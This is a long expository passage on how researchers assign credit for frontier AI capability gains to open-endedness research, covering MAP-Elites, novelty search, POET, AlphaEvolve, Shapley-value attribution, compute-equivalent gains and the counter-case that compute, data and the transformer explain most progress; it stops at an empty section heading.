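# Attributing frontier AI capability gains to particular lines of research

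## What it means to credit a capability gain to a line of research

Open-endedness research tries to build AI systems that keep producing new and worthwhile things, as biological evolution and human science do. The term came into wide use in the study of artificial life, and researchers have since applied the field's methods to large language models. Supporters now claim that this research drives progress in the most capable AI systems and helps make them safe. Both claims raise the question of how much weaker today's AI systems would be if open-endedness research had never existed.

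Nobody can rerun the history of AI to find out, so researchers remove components from working systems, fit statistical models to past results, count citations, and read what developers disclose about their own products. Each of these methods answers a slightly different question from the one above, which causes much of the disagreement about credit.

Frontier capability is what the most capable AI systems can do at a given date. A method that doubles a small academic model's score may leave the frontier unchanged. It can advance the frontier only if it, or a method derived from it, reaches a production system, meaning a model or tool that a developer trains, deploys or relies on, rather than a research prototype.

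A research lineage is a series of works in which later ones build on the methods or ideas of earlier ones. Its counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The LessWrong essay *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* argues that a discovery probably had little counterfactual impact if somebody else would have made it shortly afterwards. By this standard, even an indispensable idea contributes very little if three other groups were about to publish it.

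### Open-endedness

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing results that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from Google DeepMind, formalizes this idea as two conditions.

Picture an observer who watches a system put out one artifact after another: aircraft designs, say, or programs, or strategies for a game. Having seen the artifacts up to time $t$, the observer forecasts a later one, number $T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error of that forecast, and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over whatever chance the system involves. The system shows novelty if

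$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and choose any later artifact, and a still more surprising one comes after it. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t'\ \text{with}\ t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

The longer the observer has watched, that is, the better the forecast of any given artifact. An open-ended system meets both conditions.

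Two television sets illustrate why neither novelty nor learnability is enough on its own. The first shows only random static. An observer gradually learns the statistics of the static and is then no longer surprised, so novelty fails. The second switches every so often to an arbitrary new channel unrelated to the earlier ones. The surprises continue, but past channels don't help predict the next, so learnability fails. A productive research lab meets both conditions, at least informally. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would be surprised by Maxwell's equations and more surprised by quantum mechanics, yet reading the earlier papers makes each later paper easier to anticipate.

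Whether a stream of artifacts is both novel and learnable depends on the observer. A mouse might find a stream of aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from it. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand every design and find none of them new. Only an observer in between, such as an engineering student, would find the designs new and also learn from them. The observer also decides what counts as interesting by choosing the error measure $\ell$, which determines which features of an artifact are worth predicting. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix that measure without knowledge of the system, since otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts and be endlessly surprised by its own inventions.

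Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time horizon. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a huge space of simulated tasks, kept acquiring surprising new skills for about a month of training and then levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues class it as open-ended with a horizon of one month. A language model trained once on a fixed dataset does not qualify for an observer who can model that dataset, for the same reason that television static does not. Hughes and colleagues concede that the learnability condition is strict, since it requires the forecast to improve at every step, and they sketch a looser version in which the forecast only has to be unlikely to get worse.

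This definition identifies open-ended systems by a property they share, not by the research they built on. Hughes and colleagues' first example is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go largely by playing against itself. If every system with the property belonged to open-endedness research, the field could claim self-play and much of modern reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If a system counted only when its makers built on earlier open-endedness work, the field would be much smaller. People using these two tests can agree on every experimental result and still give wildly different answers to the opening question. The second test is the right one for assigning credit, because if a body of research had never existed, the work built on it would be missing too, but work that merely resembles it would remain.

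### Quality-diversity and MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity methods search for many good solutions that differ from one another, whereas most search algorithms look for one best solution. The simplest well-known quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) call an "illumination algorithm" in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) use both that term and "quality diversity" in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*.

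Mouret and Clune's running example is the design of fast robots, and it goes as follows.

1. The engineer chooses a score, here speed, and a few traits of interest, here height and weight. Cutting each trait into ranges gives a grid, in which every cell stands for one combination, such as tall and light.
2. The algorithm generates a batch of random designs, simulates each one, and puts it in the cell that its height and weight call for. Where two designs land in the same cell, the faster one stays.
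3. Pick: the algorithm chooses a filled cell at random and copies the design in it.
4. Mutate: it changes the copy at random, or mixes it with another design.
5. Test: it simulates the new design and records its speed, height and weight.
6. Replace: the new design goes to the cell that matches its own traits, which is often not its parent's cell. If that cell is empty, or holds a slower robot, the new design takes the place. Otherwise the algorithm throws it away and returns to step 3, until the budget runs out.

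The grid and its contents are called the archive, the store of varied past solutions from which the search picks its starting points. The solution in each cell is called an "elite". Some cells may always stay empty, either because a robot of that height and weight is physically impossible or because the search never finds one.

Keeping thousands of mediocre robots can help even if you only want the fastest one, because the route to the best design often runs through bad ones. A search that builds only on its current best design gets stuck once every small change makes that design worse. In an archive, a slow and oddly shaped robot survives because nothing else occupies its cell, and its mutated offspring may be the best design in a quite different cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions cell by cell than separate searches aimed at those same cells.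 The method needs a large number of tests, as Vassiliades and Mouret point out. This is no great burden when a test takes a second on one processor, but it is a serious one when a test takes a day.

Code evolution applies the same loop to software. A language model repeatedly rewrites programs, replacing the random mutation described above, and an automatic test determines which versions to keep. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the prominent example. The obvious alternative is best-of-N, which samples N independent answers from the model and keeps the one that tests best. Best-of-N has no archive, and the model doesn't build on earlier answers.

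### A common unit for gains

The basic experiment on any such system is an ablation, which removes or replaces one component and measures the resulting loss in performance. A loss of ten points on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a loss of ten points on a coding test, and harder still to compare with a change in how well a model predicts text. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute, the amount of calculation spent on training a model, as a "common currency". Their procedure has four steps. Train a model with compute $C$ and measure its performance $p$. Add the innovation at the same $C$ and measure the new performance $p^*$. Estimate the compute $C'$ that the plain model would need in order to reach $p^*$. The compute-equivalent gain is then

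$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

An innovation that halves the compute needed for a given result has a gain of 2. Often researchers can't determine the exact gain and have to use a lower bound. If a small model with the innovation beats a model without it that was trained with 20 times as much compute, the gain is more than 20.

Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an innovation as useful as five times the compute, because extra training tends to help with everything, while teaching a model to use a calculator helps mainly with arithmetic. The warning applies with some force to archive searches, which have little to offer on tasks that can't be tested automatically.

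The gain can also change with the size of the model. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore replace the single number with a function $f(C)$, defined so that the new method with compute $C/f(C)$ matches the old method with compute $C$. If $f$ is constant, one experiment at any size is enough to measure the gain. If $f$ varies, the method is a scale-dependent innovation, and results from small models can be badly misleading about its effect on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues also allow for methods that do harm at small scale and good at large scale, which a small experiment would lead researchers to discard.

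### Four measures of contribution

After choosing a unit, we still have to divide the credit for a joint result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong language model and an archive search together score 60 on a benchmark of coding problems. Plain sampling from the strong model scores 50, and the archive search with a weak model scores 5. With neither component, plain sampling from the same weak model scores 0. How much of the 60 should be credited to the archive search?

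One way to assign credit is to remove each component and measure how far the score falls. Without the archive, the score falls from 60 to 50, so the archive gets 10 points. Without the strong model, it falls from 60 to 5, so the model gets 55. These credits sum to 65, five more than the total to be shared. The model alone scores 50 and the archive alone scores 5, so the other five points appear only when both are present, and this method credits them to both components.

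Adding each component alone, starting from nothing, errs in the opposite direction. It credits 5 points to the archive and 50 to the model, which leaves 5 points of the joint score uncredited.

Measuring a component alone and measuring it by removal are both special cases of one procedure, which *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, by Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, explains for collections of problem-solving programs. Components join one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in score when it joins. Measuring a component alone assumes that it joined first, while measuring by removal assumes that it joined last. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, met the same dependence on order when they tried to split the improvement of image classifiers among algorithms, data and compute. When new values replace old ones one factor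 at a time, each factor's share depends on the order of the replacements.

Their remedy, and that of Fréchette and colleagues, is the Shapley value, which averages a component's added value over every possible order. For $n$ components, with $v(S)$ the score of a set $S$ and $P_i^\pi$ the components that precede $i$ in the order $\pi$,

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^\pi)\Big).$$

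Two components can be added in only two orders. The archive adds 5 if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 7.5. The model adds 50 if it joins first and 55 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 52.5.

| Measure | Archive search | Strong model | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing it | 10 | 55 | 65 |
| Gain from adding it alone | 5 | 50 | 55 |
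| Shapley value | 7.5 | 52.5 | 60 |

The Shapley values sum to 60 because the rule splits the five shared points in half. Only this rule satisfies all four of the properties that Fréchette and colleagues list: the shares add up to the total; a component that never changes any score gets nothing; two components that always add the same amount get equal shares; and if the score is the sum of two scores, each component's share is the sum of its shares of those two.

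The Shapley value is a fair rule for a given list of components, but its results depend on how the list is drawn up. Suppose a rival group had independently produced a second archive method that does exactly the same job, and the system now includes both. Removing either one doesn't affect performance, so measuring credit by removal gives each method zero, which is the defect that Fréchette and colleagues identify in that measure. The Shapley value does better and gives each method about 3.3. Together, however, the two methods get 6.7, where a single archive method got 7.5, and the difference goes to the model. Splitting a field into many overlapping contributions, or lumping it into one, can therefore shift credit even when the system's performance stays the same.

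Another difficulty is that most of the orders in the Shapley average could never have happened. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) consider two programs from 2015 that each solve a different problem and a program from 2016 that solves both. The ordinary Shapley value gives the 2016 program 1 and each older program 0.5, although the 2016 program solved nothing new. Their temporal Shapley value averages only over orders that fit the dates of invention, so the 2016 program gets 0 and each older program gets 1.

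Kotthoff and colleagues designed this rule to protect early ideas. It does so when the ideas are substitutes, but when they are complements it gives the earlier one less credit than the ordinary Shapley value would. MAP-Elites dates from 2015, before today's strong language models, so in the invented example the archive has to come first and the model second. The archive then gets 5, less than its ordinary Shapley value, because the model that made it useful did not exist yet. Whether accounting for dates raises or lowers the credit for open-endedness methods therefore depends on whether they are substitutes for large models or complements to them, which is an empirical question.

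The three measures so far hold the rest of the world fixed. When an experimenter removes the archive from a system, nobody invents a replacement. If open-endedness research had never existed, people would have tried other things, and some of those would have worked, so removal can overstate what the lineage contributed. It can also understate the contribution if archive searches earlier helped produce training data for the strong model, because the system keeps that benefit after the archive is removed.

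The fourth measure is how much sooner a result arrived because of the lineage, taking into account what other researchers would have done without it. If a capability arrived in January, and other researchers would have reached it by a different route in July, the lineage contributed six months. This measure comes closest to answering the opening question, but it is also the hardest of the four to observe because the July date is hypothetical.

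### Gains that multiply, and what six months are worth

Compute-equivalent gains mostly multiply, whereas benchmark points add, so an innovation's share of a combined compute gain, measured on an ordinary linear scale, depends on when it is introduced. Suppose one innovation halves the compute needed for a result and another cuts it to an eighth, for a combined gain of 16. Together they raise the gain by 15, from 1 to 16. If the smaller innovation comes first, it raises the gain from 1 to 2, which is one fifteenth of the total rise. If it comes second, it raises the gain from 8 to 16, which is more than half.

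Logarithms remove the ambiguity, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The smaller innovation contributes one doubling and the larger contributes three, in either order, so their shares are 25% and 75%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this scale to calculate the share due to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The transformer's gain was about 7-fold, out of a total of roughly 20,000-fold over nine years, so its share is $\log 7/\log 20{,}000$, or about 20%. Dividing 7 by 20,000 would instead give a few hundredths of one percent.

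A share of credit on the logarithmic scale is not a share of the compute required, and losing the innovation with 75% of the credit in the example above would multiply the compute required by eight. Logarithmic gains also stop adding up when innovations interfere with each other. Gundlach and colleagues found this in a set of changes whose separate gains multiplied to 21.7 but whose combined gain was 7.9. In such cases, each innovation's credit again depends on the order in which the innovations are added, so the Shapley average is needed again, this time applied to the logarithms.

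The time measure converts to the same unit. Suppose training efficiency grows by a factor of $g$ each year, so that a given result needs $1/g$ as much compute as it did a year before. A lineage that brought efficiency progress forward by $\Delta$ years then produced a gain of $g^{\Delta}$. If efficiency triples each year, six months correspond to a gain of $3^{0.5}$, or about 1.7. Without the research, today's systems would perform like systems trained on about 58% of the compute. Conversely, at the same rate, a gain of 2 corresponds to $\log 2/\log 3$ of a year, or about seven and a half months.

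The rate $g$ must include only efficiency growth, because developers also spend more on compute every year and would presumably have done so without the lineage.

Tripling is an assumption, but it is close to a published estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a given level of language modelling halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. More recent guesses are higher. A newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI puts progress at around tenfold a year once training after the initial run is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, six months of progress amounts to a factor of 3.2, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 7. A head start is worth more in a fast-moving field, but it probably also lasts less time because rivals move fast too.

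Testing the claim about safety means doing the same exercise twice, once for capability and once for safety. Differential progress is the advance of safety relative to capability, and research changes it by advancing one more than the other. Suppose, with invented figures again, that a lineage brings a dangerous capability forward by six months and the safeguard against it by two. A list of the lineage's achievements could truthfully include both, but relative to the capability, the safeguard arrives four months later than it would have without the research.

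## The case that open-endedness research drives frontier capability

Supporters of open-endedness research say that some AI systems that make new discoveries already rely on its methods, and that progress toward superhuman AI will depend on them even more. Their case starts from an argument about search that predates large language models.

### The stepping-stone argument

The usual way to improve a program by trial and error is to score each attempt by how close it comes to the goal, then build on the attempts with the highest scores. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, argued that this score can keep a search from reaching the goal. They later used the example of a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart looks like progress but gets you nowhere, and the way out starts with pushing them together. They call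 an objective like this deceptive. The intermediate states that lead to the goal, its "stepping stones", often look nothing like it.

Their alternative, novelty search, leaves the goal out of the scoring altogether. A candidate $x$ scores well if its behaviour is far from behaviours the search has already produced:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ most similar candidates, drawn from the current population and from an archive of past candidates that were unusual when they appeared. If the score passes a threshold, $x$ joins the archive. For example, when novelty search is applied to a simulated two-legged robot, every candidate falls over at first, and those that fall in a new way score higher. Once the search has used up the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

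Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested novelty search on small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. They defined a robot's behaviour as its final position. For comparison, they ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a reward for ending close to the goal. In a hard maze, where dead ends lead close to the goal, goal-based search succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, random selection in 4, and novelty search in 39.

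They also found that the method fails when two of the outer walls are removed and robots can wander off into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for the goal-based search. The robots now had endless trivial ways to end up somewhere new. A language model can likewise produce endless trivially different answers, so using novelty there requires some way of telling which differences matter.

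*Abandoning Objectives* is about mazes and walking robots, but its intended lesson is much broader. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, "the more ambitious the objective is, the less informative the gradient" that leads to it. If so, the gradient should be least informative for an objective as ambitious as general AI. The maze results give only modest support for this, because Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive. The results show that deception can defeat a goal-based search, but they don't establish how many real research problems are deceptive.

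### AI-generating algorithms

In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, one of the two inventors of MAP-Elites, turned this line of thought into a programme for building general AI. He contrasts it with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers discover the components of intelligence one by one and then somehow combine them. An AI-generating algorithm would instead learn as much of the design as possible. Its three pillars are searching automatically for neural network architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating training environments.

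The third pillar, which Clune considers the hardest and least studied, involves open-endedness. Nobody knows how to write a score that would guide a search all the way to general intelligence. In an example he takes from Stanley and Lehman, selecting bacteria by their IQ test results would never produce a human, because every bacterium would get the same score. Clune therefore proposes algorithms that keep generating new challenges and solutions to them, and he expects that one of those solutions will eventually be general AI.

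He gives several reasons to think this could be the fastest route. Learned systems have repeatedly overtaken hand-designed ones, most clearly in computer vision, where researchers designed visual features by hand until about 2012. The approach can also use whatever computing power becomes available. And it has worked once already, when Darwinian evolution produced the human mind, although that took an enormous amount of computation.

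The first two reasons don't favour open-endedness in particular. Training a large language model on a great deal of text also replaces hand design with learning and absorbs compute. Clune himself had "high uncertainty" about which path would win, and expected the manual path to produce better systems in the near to middle term. His caution was justified, since five years later Hughes and colleagues, who are on his side of the argument, attributed the recent surge in AI capability mainly to training on internet-scale data.

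### Why superhuman AI would have to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues' claims for open-endedness are mostly about future systems. By definition, they reason, a superhuman AI performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. It must therefore keep finding solutions that are new to people, and people must be able to understand those solutions if the system is to be useful and safe. They define a system as open-ended if what it produces is new and learnable to a human observer, so they conclude that superhuman AI must be open-ended.

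Hughes and colleagues then argue that larger datasets alone won't be enough. They doubt that anyone could collect in advance a dataset containing everything a model would need, though one might exist in principle. Discovery depends on reacting to what one has just found, and people seldom write down how they arrived at an idea. They expected models trained on passively collected data to plateau soon.

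The last part of the argument is that the time is right for open-ended systems. Earlier ones were confined to games and toy worlds, because a search in a larger space finds too many novelties that nobody cares about. Language models have learned human ideas of what is interesting, so they can supply the judgement that the search lacked in the maze without walls. Hughes and colleagues argue that combining language models with open-ended search is the fastest path to superhuman AI.

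The first step is close to true by definition, but it describes the finished system, not the research behind it. Only the last step is about research, and it is very broad. Hughes and colleagues list reinforcement learning, self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary algorithms as ways forward. Nearly any method that lets a model learn from its own attempts would fit that list, so the forecast could come true even if the open-endedness line of research contributed little.

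### From novelty search to language models that edit code

The claim about the past is more specific and rests on a series of systems. In Clune's account, novelty search produces variety but doesn't select for quality. Quality-diversity methods added competition among similar candidates, first in Novelty Search with Local Competition and then, in 2015, in MAP-Elites. Clune attributes much of their success to "goal switching", which occurs when a design that evolved in one cell of the archive takes over another. He compares this to the microwave oven, which came from work on radar rather than from attempts to build a faster stove. Mouret and Clune called their original data preliminary and asked readers not to draw firm conclusions about performance. By 2019 Clune could cite stronger results, including a robot that adapted to serious damage within two minutes and a large advance on Montezuma's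 Revenge, an Atari game notorious for its rare rewards.

All these methods search for solutions to a problem that a person has set. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), the algorithm creates the problems as well. POET begins with an easy obstacle course and a two-legged agent learning to cross it. When the agent does well enough, POET copies the course with small changes, such as a wider gap or a taller stump. It tests the current agents on the new course and discards it if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any. Otherwise, a copy of the best agent starts training on the new course, while training continues on the old ones. Agents also move between courses, and Clune reports that an agent from another course often made progress where a course's own agent had stopped improving. Hughes and colleagues add that POET's agents eventually solved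 courses that direct training could not. But the generator could vary only a few features of the terrain, so POET was bound to run out of new challenges. The follow-up paper, *Enhanced POET* (2020), also describes the original demonstration as still struggling to balance creativity with optimization.

Language models entered this line of research in 2022. Researchers had long tried to evolve computer programs, but random changes to code usually break it. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced the random changes with edits from a language model trained on changes made by human programmers. In a preliminary test, they planted up to five bugs in a short program and looked for a single edit that would fix them all. Random mutation never fixed five bugs in 100,000 tries, but the language model did.

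For the main experiment, they put this model inside MAP-Elites. The programs described simulated walking robots made of masses and springs, and the archive sorted the robots by height, width and mass into a $12\times12\times12$ grid (1,728 cells). Each run tested about a million edited programs. Starting from a single crude design, most runs filled nearly the whole grid. Lehman and colleagues then trained a language model on the results, and it learned to design a suitable walker for a given terrain. The original model had not been trained on such robots. On a small scale, this showed how an archive search can improve a model itself, a kind of contribution that a later ablation does not detect.

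Google DeepMind (2023) followed with FunSearch, which combined a language model with evolution to work on open problems in mathematics and computer science. The company presented its results as the first discoveries made on such problems with a language model. But according to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), FunSearch evolved only one short Python function at a time, needed millions of samples from the language model, and did no better with a larger model.

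### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, is the supporters' best example. The user provides a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it. For example, if the task is to find the largest graph with some property, the function runs the program, checks that the resulting graph has the property, and returns its size. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following loop.

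1. **Choice of parents.** A program database holds earlier programs together with their scores. AlphaEvolve draws one program from it as the parent, which it will modify, and several others as "inspirations".
2. **Prompt.** It assembles a prompt from the parent, the inspirations, their scores, and instructions for proposing a change. The user can add background material such as research papers. A language model also suggests instructions of its own, and these evolve in a separate database.
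3. **Model edits.** Two language models propose changes. In the 2025 version, Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. A proposal usually consists of passages of code to find and the passages that should replace them. Applying these edits to the parent gives a child program.
4. **Automatic evaluation.** AlphaEvolve runs the child on small, easy tests first and moves on to harder ones only if the results are promising. It can afford roughly 100 hours of computing on a single candidate, spread over many machines.
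5. **Return to the database.** Promising children go into the database with their scores, where they can become parents or inspirations in later rounds.

AlphaEvolve's database draws on quality-diversity research. Novikov and colleagues write that MAP-Elites and "island-based population models" together inspired its algorithm. An island model divides the population into groups that evolve largely separately, so that one early success can't take over the whole population. The white paper does not specify which traits define the MAP-Elites cells or how the two designs fit together. It also places AlphaEvolve in the older tradition of genetic programming.

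AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two $4\times4$ matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on a method that needs 49. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google also uses some of AlphaEvolve's output in data centres and in training Gemini, and supporters need this kind of link to production systems to make their case.

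According to the white paper, asking AlphaEvolve to improve several scores at once often raises the one users want, even when they care about only that score. This fits the stepping-stone argument particularly well. Novikov and colleagues suggest that it may happen because programs that excel in different ways give the language model more varied examples to draw on.

The white paper gives weaker support to this case when it explains AlphaEvolve's advance over FunSearch. Novikov and colleagues name three main differences: AlphaEvolve evolves whole codebases, it can pursue several objectives, and it uses frontier language models with much richer prompts. They do not include a better archive. Lehman, Stanley and Clune also did not co-write the paper, so this part of the lineage depends on ideas passing between groups rather than on the same people developing them.

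### From obstacle courses to generated worlds

Supporters claim that open-endedness research also contributes to frontier capability through the environments in which agents train. POET's obstacle courses were followed by XLand, a family of simulated three-dimensional worlds in which DeepMind trained the agent AdA. Hughes and colleagues say the second version of XLand has 25 billion possible tasks, and that the training process picks those with the most potential for learning. They place both AdA and POET in the tradition of unsupervised environment design, in which the curriculum adapts to the agent's current ability.

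The next step was to generate the worlds themselves. Air Street Press' *2025 is the year of open-endedness* (2025), an investor's newsletter, reports a talk by Edward Hughes of Google DeepMind, who said that even XLand was far poorer than reality, so DeepMind built Genie, a model that turns a text prompt or a picture into a playable environment. Genie learned from 200,000 hours of online gameplay video. Its successor, Genie 2, produces more consistent worlds, in which other agents can be tested.

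The experiments with POET and AdA are well documented. A researcher who worked at the company has attested to the connection between XLand and Genie, though his account is retrospective and he is an advocate. The evidence linking these worlds to frontier capability is weaker still. Hughes and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models like Genie "could" supply an endless curriculum for training agents, which is a proposal rather than evidence that any production system had learned this way. Genie also owes a great deal to those 200,000 hours of video, so people who credit progress to data can also cite it as evidence.

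### Who now claims the lineage

By 2026 several companies were presenting open-endedness as the foundation of their business. Recursive Superintelligence launched publicly in May with $650 million in funding, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026). The company says in its announcement that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". The wording is close to that of Hughes and colleagues. Tim Rocktäschel, one of those colleagues, is a co-founder of the company, as is Clune.

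Clune's *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for the same thing, which greatly expands the range of work that counts as part of this line of research. His 2019 paper described an algorithm that starts from almost nothing and invents its own challenges, but "self-improving AI" also includes a language model that tunes its successor's training code, even if nobody involved knew of POET.

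Recursive's backers repeat the claim. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, praises the company's "open-ended architecture" in *Recursive Superintelligence*. Amazon, whose cloud business has a $410 million agreement with Recursive, published a release crediting the founders with major advances in open-ended algorithms. GV co-led the funding round that valued Recursive at $4.65 billion, so it gains if others believe the claim. Amazon has an interest in promoting a large customer.

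In June 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a laboratory for recursive self-improvement and listed six projects under the heading "Our Lineage". They include the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, and ShinkaEvolve, a code evolution system that Sakana says solved hard optimization problems with only 150 samples. Sakana took part in all six, three of them with university partners, and the earliest dates from 2024. The list omits novelty search, MAP-Elites and *Evolution through Large Models*, so it is a record of Sakana's own work and weak evidence of where its ideas came from. Sakana also makes a commercial and national argument that self-improvement can work on modest amounts of compute, and that Japan, which can't match the largest American and Chinese clusters, is therefore a good place to pursue it.

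Stanley now leads a nine-person open-endedness team at Lila Sciences, which is building automated laboratories. In the company's profile, *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), he calls the subject "mission critical" for the company. The profile says that researchers at Google DeepMind, Meta and Sakana AI have adopted quality-diversity methods, but it doesn't name the systems involved. Clune, who is quoted praising the team, is a longtime collaborator and co-founded a company built on the same idea.

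The most informative remarks in the profile don't help Lila's case. Lehman, who has joined Stanley at Lila, says Uber and OpenAI treated open-endedness as "an interesting side quest". He worked at both, and *Evolution through Large Models* came out of OpenAI, so he was well placed to know how much the company relied on the field at the time. Another member of the team, Thomas Sheppard, sees only "incremental or derivative creativity" in systems like AlphaEvolve and thinks transformative creativity probably needs another breakthrough.

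### What the view predicts

If archives drive discovery, removing them should hurt most when a solution needs many successive improvements and each is hard to find. Suppose a solution takes $m$ improvements in a row, and each attempt finds the next one with probability $p$. A search that saves its progress needs about $m/p$ attempts, while best-of-N needs about $1/p^m$ because it has to find all $m$ improvements in one answer. With $p=1/10$ and three improvements, that is 30 attempts against 1,000. A stronger model with $p=1/2$ would need 6 against 8, so saving progress would hardly matter. But AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program took 15 successive changes, and for a chain of that length even the stronger model would need 30 attempts with saved progress and roughly 33,000 without it.

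Saving progress doesn't require an archive, however. A search that keeps only its best program does just as well in this calculation, provided every step raises the score. The archive itself helps when the path to a good solution runs through worse ones, as in the hard maze. A fair ablation should therefore compare the archive with both best-of-N and a search that always builds on its current best. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve did worse without evolution, but their comparison gave the model the same starting program every time, which removed both the saved progress and the variety.

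If the view is right, developers should also be using these methods in the systems they depend on. Tools that write production code should keep archives of varied solutions, and leading models should be trained in environments that adapt to the learner. It would count against the view if these methods appeared mainly in research papers and in announcements by companies founded to pursue them.

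## The case that compute, data and a few large changes explain most gains

The main statistical studies of AI progress attribute it to training language models with vastly more compute and better data, and to a few changes of method, above all the transformer, that used compute more efficiently. They do not mention open-endedness. If these factors explain nearly all of the improvement, little of it can be credited to any single small field. Most of the evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

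### The 22,000-fold estimate

The usual starting point is the eight-month halving of compute requirements that Ho and colleagues inferred from the records of past models. They collected results for more than 400 language models on a few standard texts, and about 231 of these came with enough information to use. For each model they noted its loss $L$, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, its number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers inside it), the size $D$ of its training dataset, and its publication date. Earlier work had found that these quantities roughly follow a scaling law:

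$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as a larger model and more data, and that this effect grows exponentially with the year $Y$:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)},\qquad D_{\text{eff}}=D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}.$$

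They then estimated the rates $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ that best explain why a newer model predicts better than an older one of the same size trained on the same amount of data. Together the two rates give a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months).

The data begin in 2012, but the 22,000-fold figure comes from compounding this trend from 2014 to 2023. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and Ho and colleagues say their dataset contains no gain of even 10,000-fold. Over the same years, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounted for nearly 60% of the combined growth. A Shapley analysis attributed 60–95% of the improvement in prediction to scaling up models and datasets and 5–40% to algorithms.

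The transformer's estimated 7-fold gain is about a fifth of the algorithmic total on the logarithmic scale. The estimate comes from adding a term to the fit that lets transformers have a lower loss than other designs of the same size and date. Its interval runs from 3.3-fold to 45.7-fold, or a share of 12% to 39%.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out a more serious weakness in the method. The fit treats all developers in a given year as having equally good algorithms. But some have better algorithms than others, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If developers with better algorithms tend to use less data, the fit underestimates the value of data and overestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If they tend to use more, it does the opposite. In Whitfill's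 simulations, a true rate of progress of 45% a year was estimated as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

Some evidence suggests the estimate is too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give an exponent $\beta$ of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Taken at face value, this means the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too fast. Because the rate sits in an exponent, applying that correction to the whole trend would shrink the total from 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill calls this a first pass and says the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, a lead author on the original estimate, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks efficiency improves several-fold each year, because quite different approaches point that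 way.

Measuring progress by benchmark performance instead of loss doesn't help much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives direct estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability a year, and it has too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

### Taking a transformer apart

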